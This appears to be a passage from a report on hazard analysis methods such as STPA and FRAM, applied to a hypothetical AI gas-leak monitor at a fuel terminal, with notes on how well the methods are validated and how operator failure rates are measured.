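| Someone or something gives it when it does harm | A real leak produces such odd readings that the monitor takes them for a sensor fault and withholds the warning |
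| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor withdraws a forecast after the operator has begun to act on it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The monitor goes on withholding forecasts after a technician has repaired the sensor |

The second row describes a danger that neither the forecaster nor the monitor poses alone. In the fourth step, the analysts ask what the operator would see at that moment. If the screen looks the same for a forecast of "no gas" as for no forecast at all, the operator will assume that all is well. The remedy is to require that the display distinguish the two, which costs little if it is specified before installation.

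The fourth step depends heavily on what the analysts know and are willing to say. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes an imaginary safety meeting before a flight trial. An operator asks whether some equipment can work in a certain flight profile, and nobody knows. A junior engineer worries that too many tasks will distract the pilot, but isn't sure it matters and keeps quiet. To catch such doubts, Leong and colleagues compiled a checklist of possible causes from literature on more than 30 topics, under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The safety team then records each suspicion and tracks it as knowledge improves. The paper shows that the approach can be fitted into STPA, and warns against relying too much on the checklist.

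The evidence on how well STPA finds hazards is favourable but limited. Leveson has described a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, in which teams applied several methods to the design of a nuclear plant and only STPA found a scenario that had occurred there. Because she invented STPA, independent results are stronger evidence. In a 2019 case study of a car's collision-avoidance system, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component can fail. The two methods found almost all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures, which is a good reason to use both.

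STPA mainly requires time from people who know the system. For a terminal with 15 commands, analysts have 60 combinations to consider in the third step alone, and each unsafe one may have several causes. STPA also does not estimate probabilities. It could show that the monitor might confuse operators, but not whether they would fail on 12 or 15 per cent of alerts.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to newer AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Aarya Doshi and colleagues propose using STPA to find hazards in an agent's workflow, then turning the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce,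 such as limits on where the agent may send data. Both papers concern AI that acts, so they are less useful for studying operators who receive advice from AI, and neither provides accident data.

### FRAM

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, starts from ordinary work instead of from losses. The analyst interviews the people who do the job, and often watches them, to learn how it really gets done. The method then has four steps:

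1. Describe each function, meaning something that people or machines do, by six aspects.
2. Describe how the function varies in practice, for example in its timing or precision.
3. Examine how variations in one function affect the next, and whether they cancel out or reinforce each other.
4. Decide how to monitor or dampen the variations that could combine dangerously.

For the function "close the valve", the six aspects might be:

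- Input, which starts the function: a warning from the AI system.
- Output: a closed valve.
- Precondition, which must hold beforehand: the valve controls have power.
- Resource, which the function uses: an operator who is free to act.
- Control, which guides it: the bunkering procedure.
- Time: the 200 seconds before the gas reaches the limit.

The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another function. The analyst draws these connections as a network and looks for "functional resonance", Hollnagel's term for small variations that combine into a large one. Suppose that the terminal's input check takes 15 seconds, the operator's diagnosis 90, a supervisor's approval 60 and closing the valve 30. The total is 195 seconds, just within the limit. If each step takes 10 per cent longer on a busy night, the total rises to about 215 seconds and the shutdown stops the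 transfer, even though nobody has made an error and no single delay would concern the person responsible for it.

The interviews might also reveal that experienced operators phone the supervisor while still diagnosing the leak, which saves most of a minute but is not in any written procedure. FRAM is well suited to finding such adjustments.

In 2010 Ivonne Herrera and Rogier Woltjer applied FRAM and a timeline-based method to the same incident involving a Norwegian airliner. The timeline was better at showing what happened, when, and who was involved, while FRAM explained more about how conditions and functions had affected one another. Because the comparison covered only one past incident and looked at how each method described it, it does not show whether FRAM helps to prevent accidents.

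FRAM's networks quickly become hard to read. With 20 functions, there are 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 possible connections, and an analyst has to decide which of them matter. Two analysts may well draw different networks of the same control room. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (2025), Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tried to reduce this work by using chatbots on examples from healthcare and aviation. The chatbots helped to produce a first model and suggested other perspectives, but experts had to check the output. A chatbot also cannot include the telephone call in a model unless someone has told it about the call.

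Like STA, much of the work in this field is weakly validated. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina cite a review of ten years of articles in the journal *Safety Science*, which found that 63 per cent of those proposing a new safety model did not validate it.

### Measuring the operators

Analysts can use the methods in sequence. They can use FRAM or STPA to find that the monitor affects the operators, and then the event tree to find that the decision depends on whether the operators fail on more than 12.8 per cent of alerts. The company then has to measure that failure rate with the monitor switched on.

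If the true rate is 10 per cent, the company needs about 850 simulated alerts to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the rate is below 12.8 per cent. This figure is correct only if the alerts are independent. Ten operators who each handle 85 alerts provide less information, because one badly confused person will fail repeatedly.

Operators adapt, so the company should repeat the measurement once they are used to the monitor, and again after each model update. Real alerts can't replace the simulator, because a terminal with one release a month would need about 70 years to collect 850 alerts.
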